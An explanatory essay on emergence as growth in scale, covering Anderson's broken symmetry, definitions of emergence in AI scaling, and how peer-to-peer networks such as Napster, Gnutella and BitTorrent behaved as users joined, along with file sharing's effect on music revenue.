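# When Growth in Scale Changes What a System Does: Peer-to-Peer File Sharing, Other Cases, and the Argument About AI

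## What it means for a change in quantity to become a change in kind

Emergence is a qualitative change that results from an increase in scale. A system grows, and at some size it does something it could not do before. Much growth only produces more of the same. For example, four people can carry about four times as many boxes into a house in an hour as one person can. But four people can also carry a piano, which one person cannot. The quantity that grows, here the number of people, is the scale variable. A phase transition is a qualitative change that happens sharply as some quantity passes a critical value. The term comes from physics, where the melting of ice is a standard example.

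Researchers have described emergence in physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computing. The subject has drawn new attention because of machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers have improved these systems in large part by making them bigger, so it matters whether a bigger system will only do the old tasks better or will also do new ones. People who expect new abilities often point to precedents outside computing, and many start from an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

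### Anderson's "More Is Different"

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972), who worked on the physics of solids at Bell Telephone Laboratories, objected to a ranking of the sciences. Some physicists reasoned that if everything obeys the same fundamental laws, then only the people looking for those laws do fundamental work, and everyone else applies the results. Anderson accepted that electrodynamics and quantum theory govern all ordinary matter, and he said that every scientist must start from reduction, the tracing of complicated things back to simple laws. But he rejected what he called the "constructionist" hypothesis, the belief that scientists who can trace things back to these laws can also start from the laws and rebuild the universe. Chemistry obeys physics, but chemists still need concepts and generalizations that nobody can read directly from the equations for a few particles.

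His main evidence is broken symmetry. A law has a symmetry if it holds equally from different viewpoints, for instance if a process and its mirror image are equally possible. An object that obeys the law breaks the symmetry when it settles into one of the equal possibilities and stays there.

Anderson shows this happening in steps as objects get larger. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively, so the molecule should have a negative end and a positive end. But about 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunneling and turns the pyramid inside out. The only state that stays constant over time is an equal mixture of the two pyramids, which has no negative or positive end. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy,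 inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has observed a measurable rate for the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and never inverts. In some crystals, every unit has a lasting positive and negative end. The reversed arrangement would have exactly the same energy, but the crystal is so large that neither heat nor tunneling could reverse it in a time comparable to the age of the universe.

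The basic laws are the same at every step of this series, but a rate falls until it can be ignored, and the object then has a lasting lopsidedness that the laws do not have. Rigidity is another new behavior. The atoms of a crystal hold fixed positions relative to one another, so a push on one face moves the whole body, and a single atom cannot be rigid in this sense. The change along the series is gradual. In Anderson's account, transitions are mathematically sharp only in an idealized limit of infinitely many particles. A visible lump of matter is so close to that limit that the difference hardly matters, while an atomic nucleus, with far fewer particles, only approaches it.

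That limit is one of Anderson's reasons for denying that anyone could rebuild the world from its laws. To derive the shape of a nucleus from scratch, a physicist would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite one. Anderson also notes that physicists took 30 years to explain superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance, after they had every law they needed. The delay is good evidence that derivation is hard but weaker evidence that it is impossible, since physicists eventually explained superconductivity without a new fundamental law.

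Anderson acknowledged that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in living things and cultures, beyond the general point that taking a system apart is easier than putting it together. Broken symmetry is well understood in crystals and magnets, but someone who cites it as a reason to expect surprises from a market or a computer program needs a separate argument for that case.

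Anderson credited Karl Marx with the remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones, and Marx had taken it from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. In *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences*, Hegel observed that water stays liquid over a range of temperatures and then turns to steam or ice, and that the constitution of a small Swiss canton does not suit a large kingdom. In *Science of Logic* he insisted that the change of quality is a leap, however gradually the quantity changes. Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels made this a general law of nature in *Dialectics of Nature*. In *Anti-Dühring* (1877) he supported it with Napoleon's remark about cavalry that two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, but 300 Frenchmen could generally beat 300 Mamelukes. McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, judged Hegel's whole treatment invalid. The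 law is also of limited practical use because it gives neither the point at which a change will come nor the reason for it. In Napoleon's example, the balance shifted because the French were disciplined and the Mamelukes were not, and discipline matters more in a large formation than in a skirmish.

### Four uses of one word

Writers use "emergence" for at least four different things: a property that a system has but its parts lack, a sudden change, a change that nobody predicted, and an ability that nobody trained a system to have. Each can occur without the others, but some cases combine several, which is probably why people switch between these meanings.

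No single molecule of a gas has a pressure, because pressure is the combined effect of a great many molecules striking a wall. Yet in a rigid tank at a steady temperature, pressure rises in step with the amount of air, with no sudden jump. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *Emergent Properties*, uses gas pressure as an example of a property that is unsurprising, since one can predict it well in advance from the properties of the molecules.

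The density of water drops abruptly when it boils. But in *Emergence*, a long review, the University of Queensland physicist McKenzie (2025) argues that a gas differs from a liquid only in density, not in kind. His reason is that a liquid can also become a gas without crossing the boiling line, if pressure and temperature are changed together, and every property then changes smoothly. If he is right, boiling no longer supports Hegel's favorite example, though freezing still does, because ice is a crystal and has an order that liquid water lacks. McKenzie also gives cases in which something new appears without a jump, such as glass, which passes smoothly from melt to solid as it cools.

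The usual example of a change that nobody predicted is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbors. Some small patterns, called gliders, keep their form and travel across the grid. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002) points out in *Varieties of Emergence* that a person who knew only the rules might well not expect gliders, even though they can be calculated from the rules and the starting position. A glider can appear without anything growing or crossing a threshold.

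Surprise is an awkward basis for a definition because it depends on who is predicting. Shalizi objects that nobody can show that a property is unpredictable, only that people have so far failed to predict it. Some changes of kind have been forecast in detail. Engels cites Dmitri Mendeleev, who arranged the chemical elements by atomic weight, found a gap after aluminum, and described the missing element's chemical properties, approximate atomic weight and density. A few years later Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which fitted the description with only slight discrepancies. Mendeleev could predict the element's properties because there was a regular pattern on either side of the gap.

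Untrained abilities are a concern mainly in machine learning. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, discuss OthelloGPT, a program trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It was never shown a board, yet it formed an internal representation of one. Nobody compared smaller and larger versions of the program, so the result does not show an effect of size. How much of a representation it formed is also disputed. One later study described it as a large bag of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the program used it to choose legal moves. With large commercial models, outsiders usually do not know what was in the training data, so an ability that looks untrained may rest on memorized examples.

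### Competing definitions

The definition that opens this section follows *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a 2022 blog post about the direction of AI by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt uses "emergence" for qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale, and reserves "phase transition" for the sharp ones. A gradual change therefore counts as emergence if it produces something qualitatively new.

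The weak point of this definition is the word "qualitative", because whether a system has changed in kind depends partly on what the observer chose to measure. In the piano example, the fourth person adds about as much upward force as each of the others did, but the piano now leaves the floor because the total force exceeds its weight. It is therefore true both that the force has only increased and that the group can now do something it couldn't do before. The claim of a change in kind still has meaning, since a family that needs its piano upstairs has good reason to care about whether the group can lift it rather than how much force they apply.

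McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, calling a property of a whole system emergent if the individual parts do not have it. Shininess qualifies, because a piece of gold is shiny and a gold atom is not. Mass, volume and electric charge do not, because the total is just the sum over the parts. McKenzie compares a whole with its parts, whereas Steinhardt compares a system with a smaller version of itself, so they can classify the same system differently. A network of ten computers has properties that no single computer has, so it is already emergent in McKenzie's sense, whatever happens when it grows to ten million. Chalmers thinks such definitions are too broad, since filing cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack. McKenzie does not claim that his definition is better than the others, but values it for being concrete enough to test which other features, such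 as suddenness or unpredictability, accompany novelty.

Krakauer and colleagues, who are affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, set a stricter condition. They say that a system has emergent properties only if its large-scale behavior permits a new, shorter description that still predicts what the system will do after most of the small-scale detail is discarded. Their main example is water in a pipe. A full account would track the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass. They state explicitly that the change need not be abrupt.

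They also think an abrupt improvement is not enough to show emergence. Their example is a computer program that works only when complete. Its performance jumps from nothing to full function when the programmer adds the last piece, but nothing emergent has happened. A language model that suddenly does better on a test might be like that program. To find out, one would have to look inside the model for a new and simpler organization. This is especially necessary because a model absorbs its structure from human text, which they call "knowledge-in" emergence, rather than generating it from simple parts as a crystal does.

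The stricter definition suits a scientist who wants to know what happened inside the system. Steinhardt's definition better suits someone deciding whether a larger model is safe to release. That person needs to know whether the model can do things the smaller one could not, and the answer matters just as much if the new ability has a messy internal cause. Krakauer and colleagues add a warning against inferring the mechanism from the behavior.

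Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and strongly emergent when nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the facts about the parts. The philosopher C. D. Broad had described the strong kind in 1925, writing that the properties of the whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*). Chalmers believes that consciousness is the one clear example of strong emergence. Anderson's crystals are weakly emergent, since he accepted that the known laws govern them. So are the piano and the Game of Life. Claims that larger AI systems will gain new abilities need only weak emergence, and those claims would be no less important if someone could in principle have deduced the abilities beforehand.

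### Measuring the growth of a language model

A language model is a machine learning system that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model is a neural network, made up of many simple connected calculations, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. Training means showing the network a great deal of text and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the real next token gets a higher probability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Developers can increase the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, and they often increase all three together, so "scale" in this field is less clearly a single quantity than temperature is in physics.

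Two measures of success matter here, and they can behave very differently. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, such as sums or exam problems, usually scored by the share the model gets right.

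Researchers have found that loss often follows a power law, a relation of the form

L = a × C^(−k)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and k are constants that researchers fit to the results of actual training runs. The mark of a power law is that multiplying C by ten always multiplies L by the same factor, wherever one starts. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the result is a straight line. A fitted formula of this sort, relating loss or task performance to model size, data or compute, is a scaling law. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a well-known set for language models in 2020. Some later formulas add a constant to the right-hand side, because no model could predict human text perfectly.

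Suppose a model starts with a loss of 4 and k is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by about 11%. The last column of the table converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct next token.

| Training compute, relative to the start | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1 in 55 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 1 in 24 |
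| 10,000 | 2.52 | 1 in 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1 in 7 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.59 | 1 in 5 |

In this example, compute grows by a factor of 100 million, and the loss falls without a sudden jump. Halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. Anyone who had measured the first few rows could have predicted the rest by extending a straight line on a log-log plot.

However, the forecast would cover only the model's average loss over all the text. Sums make up a tiny part of what people write, so a model could go from failing at addition to mastering it with almost no visible effect on that average. Benchmark scores sometimes change abruptly. In one early case that Krakauer and colleagues cite, a model with 13 billion parameters got 8% of three-digit additions right and one with 175 billion got 80%. In 2022, Jason Wei and co-authors coined the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that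 only larger models have and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller ones.

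## How a peer-to-peer network behaves as users join

File-sharing networks are easier to analyze than language models because people wrote every rule that the computers in them follow. In a peer-to-peer network, users' own computers supply the files and the bandwidth, the rate at which a connection carries data. Scale usually means the number of users. As that number rises, it affects how quickly files spread, which files a user can find, and how the network fails, in ways that depend on the network's design.

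### Napster, Gnutella and BitTorrent

Napster, which opened in 1999, kept a central index of songs but stored no songs itself. A US federal court described how the service worked in its *DMCA Ruling* in the record companies' case against Napster. After a user installed Napster's program and logged on, the program connected her to one of the company's servers, of which there were about 150. It read the names of the music files she had chosen to share and added them to the index. When she searched for a song, the server returned a list of logged-on users who had it. She picked one, and the song traveled directly from that person's hard drive to hers. By default, Napster saved new songs in the folder it shared, so a download usually made another copy available to other users.

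Gnutella, released in 2000, had no central index. A new user's program contacted a machine that was almost always online, got the addresses of other users from it, and kept connections open to a few of them (four in the first version). To search, the program sent a query to these neighbors. Each neighbor's program checked its own files and passed the query on to its other neighbors, whose programs did the same. Every query carried a counter that fell by one at each step. A program dropped a query when the counter reached zero or when it had already received that query. Replies came back along the path the query had taken, and the user then downloaded the file directly from whoever had it.

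BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, leaves searching to the web. In *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, Cohen (2003) describes how a publisher shares a large file by putting a small one on an ordinary website. The small file contains the large file's name and length, a checksum for each of its pieces, and the address of a tracker, a server that helps downloaders find one another. The publisher also runs a full-copy peer, which holds the complete file and uploads it.

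A downloader's program asks the tracker for a random list of other participants, connects to them and learns which pieces of the file each one has. Each piece is typically a quarter of a megabyte. The program picks its first piece at random, so that it soon has something to offer, and then requests whichever missing piece is rarest among its neighbors. It checks each piece against the checksum and then makes it available, so people upload long before they have the whole file. The program uploads to the four neighbors currently sending it data fastest and reviews the choice every ten seconds. It also uploads to one more neighbor, regardless of what that neighbor has sent, and changes this one every 30 seconds. Cohen compares the rule to tit-for-tat, a game theory strategy of cooperating first and then treating others as they have treated you.

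### Capacity

Kurose and Ross (2020), in the textbook chapter *Application Layer*, calculate how quickly a file can reach everyone who wants it. Suppose that N users want a file of F bits. A server can upload at u_s bits per second, and each user can upload at u and download at d. If the server does all the work, it must send N copies, which takes NF/u_s seconds. No user can receive the file in less than F/d seconds. The time until everyone has it is therefore at least

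max(NF/u_s, F/d)

If users pass the file on to one another, the server has to send each bit only once, which takes F/u_s. The limit on download speed stays the same. The users together must still receive NF bits, but the server and all the users now contribute to the uploading, at a combined rate of u_s + Nu. The time is at least

max(F/u_s, F/d, NF/(u_s + Nu))

Kurose and Ross allow each user a different speed, and assuming equal speeds only shortens the formula. They assume the server's and users' connections are the only bottlenecks. A server can reach the first bound by scheduling its uploads well. Kurose and Ross credit the second bound to Kumar and Ross's *Peer-Assisted File Distribution* (2006). A network could reach this second bound exactly if every computer forwarded each bit as soon as it arrived, and a network that forwards whole pieces comes close.

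For example, take a file of 40 megabits, about the size of a song, with u_s = 10, u = 0.5 and d = 2 megabits per second.

| Users | One server | Users sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 s | 20 s |
| 10 | 40 s | 27 s |
| 100 | 400 s | 67 s |
| 1,000 | 67 minutes | 78 s |
| 10,000 | 11 hours | 80 s |
| 1,000,000 | 46 days | 80 s |

For five users the design makes no difference, because their own download speed is the limit. After that the server's time rises in proportion to N, while the sharing time levels off at F/u, or 80 seconds, because each new user adds half a megabit per second of upload capacity as well as demand for another copy. In this calculation, adding users never shortens the download, but eventually it barely lengthens it. Both times change slope, without jumping, when the bottleneck moves from downloading to uploading.

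The bound assumes that users have something to upload, but at the start only one computer has the file. Yang and de Veciana (2004), in *Performance of Peer-to-Peer Networks*, calculated how long the file takes to spread. If users can pass on only complete files, the number of copies doubles in each round. If the first holder is an ordinary user uploading at half a megabit per second, each round in the example takes 80 seconds, and about a thousand users need ten rounds, or 800 seconds. If the file is instead split into 20 pieces that each take four seconds to send, an ideal schedule gets the whole file to everyone in 30 steps, or 120 seconds. A million users would need 40 steps, or 160 seconds, so a thousandfold increase in users adds 40 seconds.

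Yang and de Veciana also measured real BitTorrent downloads. After the release of a 1,310-megabyte file, the total transfer rate rose exponentially for about 200 minutes, although only one user had the complete file during that time. The extra capacity came from people who were still downloading. They also compared 500 files that had been available for one to four days. Downloaders received about 25 kilobytes per second when a file had 100 participants and about 40 when it had 200. Speeds were erratic below 50 participants and rose more slowly beyond 200. The comparison does not prove that a given file's downloads speed up as its crowd grows, since these were different files and the popular ones may attract people with faster connections.

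Qiu and Srikant (2004), in *Modeling and Performance Analysis of BitTorrent-Like Peer-to-Peer Networks*, modeled a steady stream of arrivals with equations for the numbers of downloaders and full-copy peers. If nobody gives up partway, the average download time in their model is

T = max(t_d, (t_u − s)/η)

where t_d is the time a user needs to download the file at full speed, t_u is the time needed to upload one copy, s is the average time that people stay after finishing, and η is the effectiveness of sharing among downloaders, from 0 to 1. With the speeds of the example and η close to 1, T is 80 seconds if people leave at once, 50 if they stay for 30 seconds, and 20 if they stay for a minute or more. The rate at which people arrive does not appear in the formula, so a popular file takes no longer to download than an obscure one.

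This result depends on users sharing pieces with each other while they are still downloading. If η is zero and people leave before they can upload one full copy, the number of peers with a full copy falls exponentially and the file disappears. Qiu and Srikant estimate that η is very close to 1 in BitTorrent. Their approximation gives about 98.5% for a file of 400 pieces when each user has only one neighbor. The estimate assumes that each user holds a random selection of the pieces, independent of what others hold.

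### Selection

A larger network also has more to choose from. If each user independently has a probability p of offering a certain song, the chance that at least one of N users offers it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A rare song that one user in 10,000 offers has a 1% chance of being available among 100 users, 10% among 1,000, 63% among 10,000 and over 99.9% among 100,000. The chance rises smoothly, but someone who looked at the network only at the smallest and largest of these sizes would think that it had gained a new ability. The rise also happens at different sizes for different songs. A song that one user in 100 offers already has a 63% chance of being available among 100 users. People with similar tastes own similar music, so real collections are not independent, and a network that grows by attracting more fans of one style gains less variety than the formula predicts.

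A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as others join. Metcalfe's law, a popular rule for the size of the effect named after Ethernet co-inventor Robert Metcalfe, holds that a network's value grows as the square of the number of users, because N users can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. In 2006 Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly objected that the people in most of those pairs have no use for each other. If a person's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, then total value grows only as N log N. When a network doubles from one million users to two million, its value is multiplied by four under Metcalfe's law and by about 2.1 under the N log N rule.

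The song formula suggests why a square law might fit a small network but fail for a large one. As long as N is far below 1/p, each user's chance of finding the song is roughly pN. If all N users look for it, about pN² of them succeed, so the total grows as the square of N, as in Metcalfe's law. Once nearly everyone can find the song, each new user adds only about one more success, and the total grows in proportion to N. Metcalfe's law also covers only the benefits of a network, and on Gnutella the work of searching could grow as the square of N too.

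### Gnutella's overload

A search finds a song only if it reaches someone who has it. On Gnutella, this depended on the number of connections and the counter. If every program keeps n connections and no two paths lead to the same user, a query reaches n users in the first step and n − 1 times as many new users in each step as in the one before. After t steps it has reached

n × [1 + (n − 1) + (n − 1)² + … + (n − 1)^(t − 1)]

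users. The first version had four connections and a counter of five, which gives 484. Even on a network of 100,000 people, such a search would have about a 5% chance of finding the rare song, and further growth would not improve it. A counter of eight would raise the reach to 13,120 users and the chance to 73%, but every search would then generate 27 times as many messages.

The alternative is to let every search reach everyone. Each computer then has to handle everybody's queries, so its load grows in proportion to N, the number of users, and the traffic on the whole network grows as N². A short query was about 83 bytes. If each person searches once every ten minutes, each user on a network of 1,000 receives about 0.14 kilobytes of queries per second, which is trivial. With 100,000 users, each receives about 14 kilobytes per second, twice what a dial-up modem of the time could handle, not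 counting replies or music files.

Gnutella's growth caused this problem within months. By August 2000 its average traffic regularly exceeded the capacity of a dial-up modem, and computers on slow connections held up the search messages they relayed for other users. The network kept running but broke into shifting fragments. At least 10,000 people used Gnutella each day, but the largest fragment typically contained only hundreds of machines. The load had risen gradually, and the failure came when it exceeded the fixed capacity of the modems.

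Later designers changed how searches travel. *Why Gnutella scales quite well*, Zwillingssterns Weltenwald's defense of the later network, accepts that broadcasting every search, as Gnutella did up to version 0.4, could not scale, but points out that in version 0.6 well-connected computers act as hubs. An ordinary user's program connects to a few hubs and gives them a summary of the words in its file names. A hub forwards a query to that user only if the summary suggests a match, so people on modems no longer carry everyone else's searches.

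A distributed hash table goes further by dividing the index among the users. Each computer stores a small part of it, and a query passes from computer to computer until it reaches the one that stores the relevant entry. In common versions, doubling the number of users adds only about one step to a query. BitTorrent later adopted such a table as another way for downloaders to find one another. Its original tracker was a central server, but Cohen put the tracker's share of the total bandwidth at only about a thousandth. Napster's index had also avoided Gnutella's problem, but it made the whole network depend on one company's servers.

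### Free riding

The capacity and selection formulas both assume that users contribute, but many did not. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, recorded messages on the network for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files. The top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of the responses to searches. Sharing many files did not guarantee that a user was useful, since many people offered files that nobody wanted.

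Adar and Huberman explained this as a social dilemma: a person who shares files bears the burden while everyone else benefits, and in a large anonymous network nobody notices who contributes. They warned that such systems might collapse. Their explanation implies that free riding should get worse as a network grows, but they measured Gnutella only once, so their data cannot show whether it does. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, a 2005 update of their data, reported that the network's performance was getting worse.

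The formulas suggest that free riding makes a network worse at every size but doesn't remove the benefit of growth. Suppose that 70% of the 10,000 users in the worked example upload nothing. The combined upload rate falls, and the minimum time rises from 80 seconds to 265, but it stays near that level however many people join, as long as the proportion of free riders is constant. If the same 70% also hide their songs, the chance of finding the rare one among 10,000 users drops from 63% to 26%, though a network about three times as large would restore it. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* also presents mathematical models in which networks work well despite a good deal of free riding. A network would collapse only if the proportion of contributors kept falling as it grew.

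BitTorrent encouraged users to contribute by giving faster downloads to those who uploaded. Kurose and Ross think that without this rule most users would have been free riders and BitTorrent would probably not have survived. But users can exploit the rule. *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* describes BitTyrant, a program designed to do this, and argues that ordinary users contribute more than they need to for their own downloads. BitTorrent therefore still relied partly on people keeping the standard settings.

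### The missing piece

BitTorrent can also fail at a true threshold. Hajek and Zhu (2010), in *The Missing Piece Syndrome in Peer-to-Peer Communication*, studied a simplified version of BitTorrent in which users arrive with no pieces, contact one another at random and leave as soon as they have the whole file. One permanent peer with the full file uploads U_s pieces per second, and an average of λ users arrive per second. They proved that the average number of users present stays finite if λ is less than U_s, but that the number of users eventually grows without limit if λ is greater than U_s.

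The trouble starts when, by chance, a large group of users are all missing the same piece and have every other one. A newcomer meets mostly members of this group, quickly collects their pieces, and joins them. Anyone who gets the missing piece has a complete file and leaves, so the piece hardly spreads. Members leave the group almost only when the permanent full-copy peer uploads the missing piece to them. About U_s users leave this way per second while nearly λ join, and the group grows by the difference. The rules are the same for every piece, and which one becomes rare is a matter of chance. Hajek and Zhu call this symmetry breaking, the same term Anderson used for crystals. The group's members all hold the same pieces, which violates Qiu and Srikant's assumption that each user holds an independent random selection.

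Hajek and Zhu simulated a file of 40 pieces with U_s set to 1. The number of users settled at around 30 and 45 at arrival rates of 0.6 and 0.8, but kept growing at 1.2 and 1.4. In the run at 1.4, most users had 39 of the pieces most of the time, and very few had piece 3. Requesting the rarest piece first does not change the threshold, because a user can choose only among the pieces that a neighbor has, and users in the large group do not have the rare one. Requesting the most common piece first does not change the threshold either.

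With quarter-megabyte pieces, the 10-megabit server from the earlier example uploads five pieces per second, so the threshold is five arrivals per second. At 4.9 arrivals per second the crowd stays bounded, but at 5.1, once the group has formed, it grows by about 8,600 people a day. The two cases could look much alike for the first few hours. The scale variable here is the arrival rate, and the number of people present is the quantity that grows without limit.

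Zhu and Hajek (2011), in *Stability of a Peer-to-Peer Communication System*, found that the remedy is cheap. If each user has time to upload an average of r further pieces between finishing and leaving, and r is below 1, the threshold rises to

λ = U_s/(1 − r)

If peers upload half a piece each after finishing their downloads, the threshold doubles, and at nine-tenths of a piece it rises tenfold. At one piece or more, the threshold disappears, as long as the permanent peer with a full copy uploads at all. One piece is typically about 0.5% of a file. The standard BitTorrent program kept uploading until the user closed its window, so peers in most real networks probably uploaded at least that much. Hajek and Zhu also expected tit-for-tat to help, though they did not calculate by how much. Their theorems concern a simplified model, but other researchers had seen signs of the same problem in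 simulations and experiments where the original source was slow.

In practice, a BitTorrent file can also become hard to find or to finish downloading when its group of users shrinks. As interest fades, fewer newcomers arrive and the last peers with full copies leave.

### Numbers and redesign

One way to separate the two causes is to ask what happens when more people run exactly the same program. As Napster gained users, they could find rarer songs. That change came from the number of users, and it counts as emergence because searches that had almost always failed became reliable, although the odds improved gradually. As more people ran BitTorrent, they could supply a file to more downloaders than its publisher's server could have handled, and this change was also gradual. Only the missing-piece instability is a phase transition, and it makes the network worse.

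More users on a single server would have meant longer waits, and more users on early Gnutella meant jammed searches. In both cases the solution was a new design that worked better with the same number of users. With 10,000 users, sharing cuts the minimum time in the example from 11 hours to 80 seconds. Redesign also accounts for much of the move to larger files. By 2003 BitTorrent routinely delivered files of hundreds of megabytes to hundreds of people at once, more because people could upload one piece of a file while they waited for the next than because of the number of users. Faster home connections also helped, and they did not depend on the number of users or the design of the network.

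## How file sharing changed music distribution, and how much of that was due to scale

Listeners copied music for one another long before Napster. Many people taped records and radio broadcasts onto cassettes, and in the 1980s record companies opposed home taping as a threat to their sales. Steinmueller (2008), in *Peer-to-Peer Media File Sharing*, points out that tape limited copying because a copy of a copy sounded worse than the original and somebody had to hand over or mail each one. Suppose each person who gets a tape makes copies for three friends, and the sound becomes too poor after three rounds of copying. One record then leads to at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 tapes. If copies never got worse, ten rounds would produce more than 88,000.

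### From cassettes to streaming

Compact discs removed the first limit. A CD holds music as digital data, and record companies sold CDs without encryption, so a computer could copy them exactly. By the late 1990s people could "rip" a CD, copying its songs to a home computer as MP3 files. At a common setting, an MP3 is about one eleventh the size of the original. The conversion slightly lowers the sound quality, but every later copy of the MP3 is identical to the first. People traded these files through websites and other servers, though working sources were often hard to find.

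Napster began as a college student's attempt to help his roommate swap music, according to the U.S. District Court's opinion in *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2000). The student, Shawn Fanning, and his partners incorporated the company in May 1999. That fall they estimated that use was more than tripling each month. Record companies sued in December. In January 2000 Northwestern University blocked Napster after finding that it accounted for 20 to 30% of the traffic on the university's servers, according to Logie's 2006 book on the public debate, *Peers, Pirates, and Persuasion*. Logie puts the number of files transferred in February 2001 at 2.8 billion, and Napster's peak at more than 80 million registered users. Some of those users had probably tried the program only once. Napster shut down its servers in July 2001, after losing in court.

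Other networks soon outgrew it. By December 2002 the network that included KaZaA had 3.5 million people online at once, and in 2006 the major networks together had about 10 million. The record companies responded with lawsuits and licenses, as Yu (2005) describes in *P2P and the Future of Private Copying*. In April 2003 Apple opened the iTunes Music Store, which sold songs for 99 cents each. That September the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, began suing hundreds of individual file sharers. Spotify, which opened in six European countries in October 2008, let people listen to a large licensed catalog free with advertisements or for a monthly fee.

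### The fall and recovery of revenue

The US recording industry took in $14.6 billion in 1999 and was growing by over 6% a year. CD sales then fell by more than 6% in 2001, almost 9% in 2002 and just over 7% in 2003. US CD shipments fell by a quarter between 2000 and 2005, to 705 million. By 2025 they were down to 29.5 million, according to the RIAA's *Year End Revenue 2025* (2026).

Worldwide revenue reached its low point of $14 billion in 2014, when CDs were still the main source of income, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*. (WIPO is the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and IFPI represents record companies internationally.) Revenue has risen every year since. In 2025 it reached $31.7 billion, 52% of it from streaming subscriptions, according to IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). These totals are not adjusted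 for inflation.

The latest American figures, in the RIAA's *2026 Mid Year Music Industry Revenue Report*, show revenue of $5.97 billion in the first half of 2026, up 6.9% from a year earlier. Streaming accounted for 82% of it, CDs for 3% and downloads for 2%. CD revenue rose 59% in a year, but from a very low base. The totals are not comparable with the 1999 figure because the RIAA now counts only wholesale revenue, as Music Business Worldwide explains in *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025*. Consumer prices have nearly doubled since 1999, so the American industry is probably still smaller in real terms than at its peak.

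Licensed streaming, rather than file sharing, became the lasting replacement for the CD, and most people who stopped buying CDs eventually got their music from companies that paid for the rights. File sharing continued, however. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016) calculate that the volume of material people obtained through it, including films and other media, grew by over 40% between 2008 and 2014.

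At first Spotify relied heavily on the file sharers' technology. Kreitz and Niemelä (2010), in *Spotify*, found that the company's servers supplied only 8.8% of the music data that people played. About 55% came from copies already stored on the listener's computer, and the remaining 36% came from other users, who therefore supplied about 80% of the data sent over the internet. In 2014 the company told the news site TorrentFreak that it was phasing this system out because it now had enough servers of its own (*Spotify Starts Shutting Down Its Massive P2P Network*).

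Peer-to-peer transfer saved Spotify money while it was small, but the company gave it up after growing much larger. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a single server fell further behind as users joined, because that calculation kept the server's capacity fixed. A company that earns money from each user can add servers as fast as it adds users, which keeps delivery times the same.

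### Did file sharing cause the fall in sales?

The timing of the decline in sales suggests that file sharing was responsible, but doesn't rule out other causes. Comparing people who download with people who don't can exaggerate the harm, because downloading appeals to people with plenty of time and little money, who might have bought few CDs anyway. Comparing albums can make downloading look as if it helps sales, because a popular album attracts both buyers and downloaders.

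To get around this, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf looked for something that changed how much Americans downloaded without otherwise affecting how many albums they bought, and chose German school holidays (*The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, 2007). German students supplied many of the files Americans downloaded, and when the students were at home, more files were available and transfers were faster.

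The economists obtained the logs of two servers on a network descended from Napster, covering 17 weeks in late 2002. The logs recorded 1.75 million downloads, about 0.01% of the world total for the period. The economists matched the American downloads to songs on 680 albums, drawn at random from the sales charts for different genres, and compared each album's downloads with its weekly sales. They found an effect on sales that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even their least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, which would be 3% of sales and less than a third of the decline in 2002.

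In *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test*, the economist Stan Liebowitz attacked Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's use of German school holidays as an instrument for file sharing. He calculated that, by their estimates, American file sharing would drop to zero if every German secondary student went to school. He took this absurd result as a sign of a serious error in their data or analysis.

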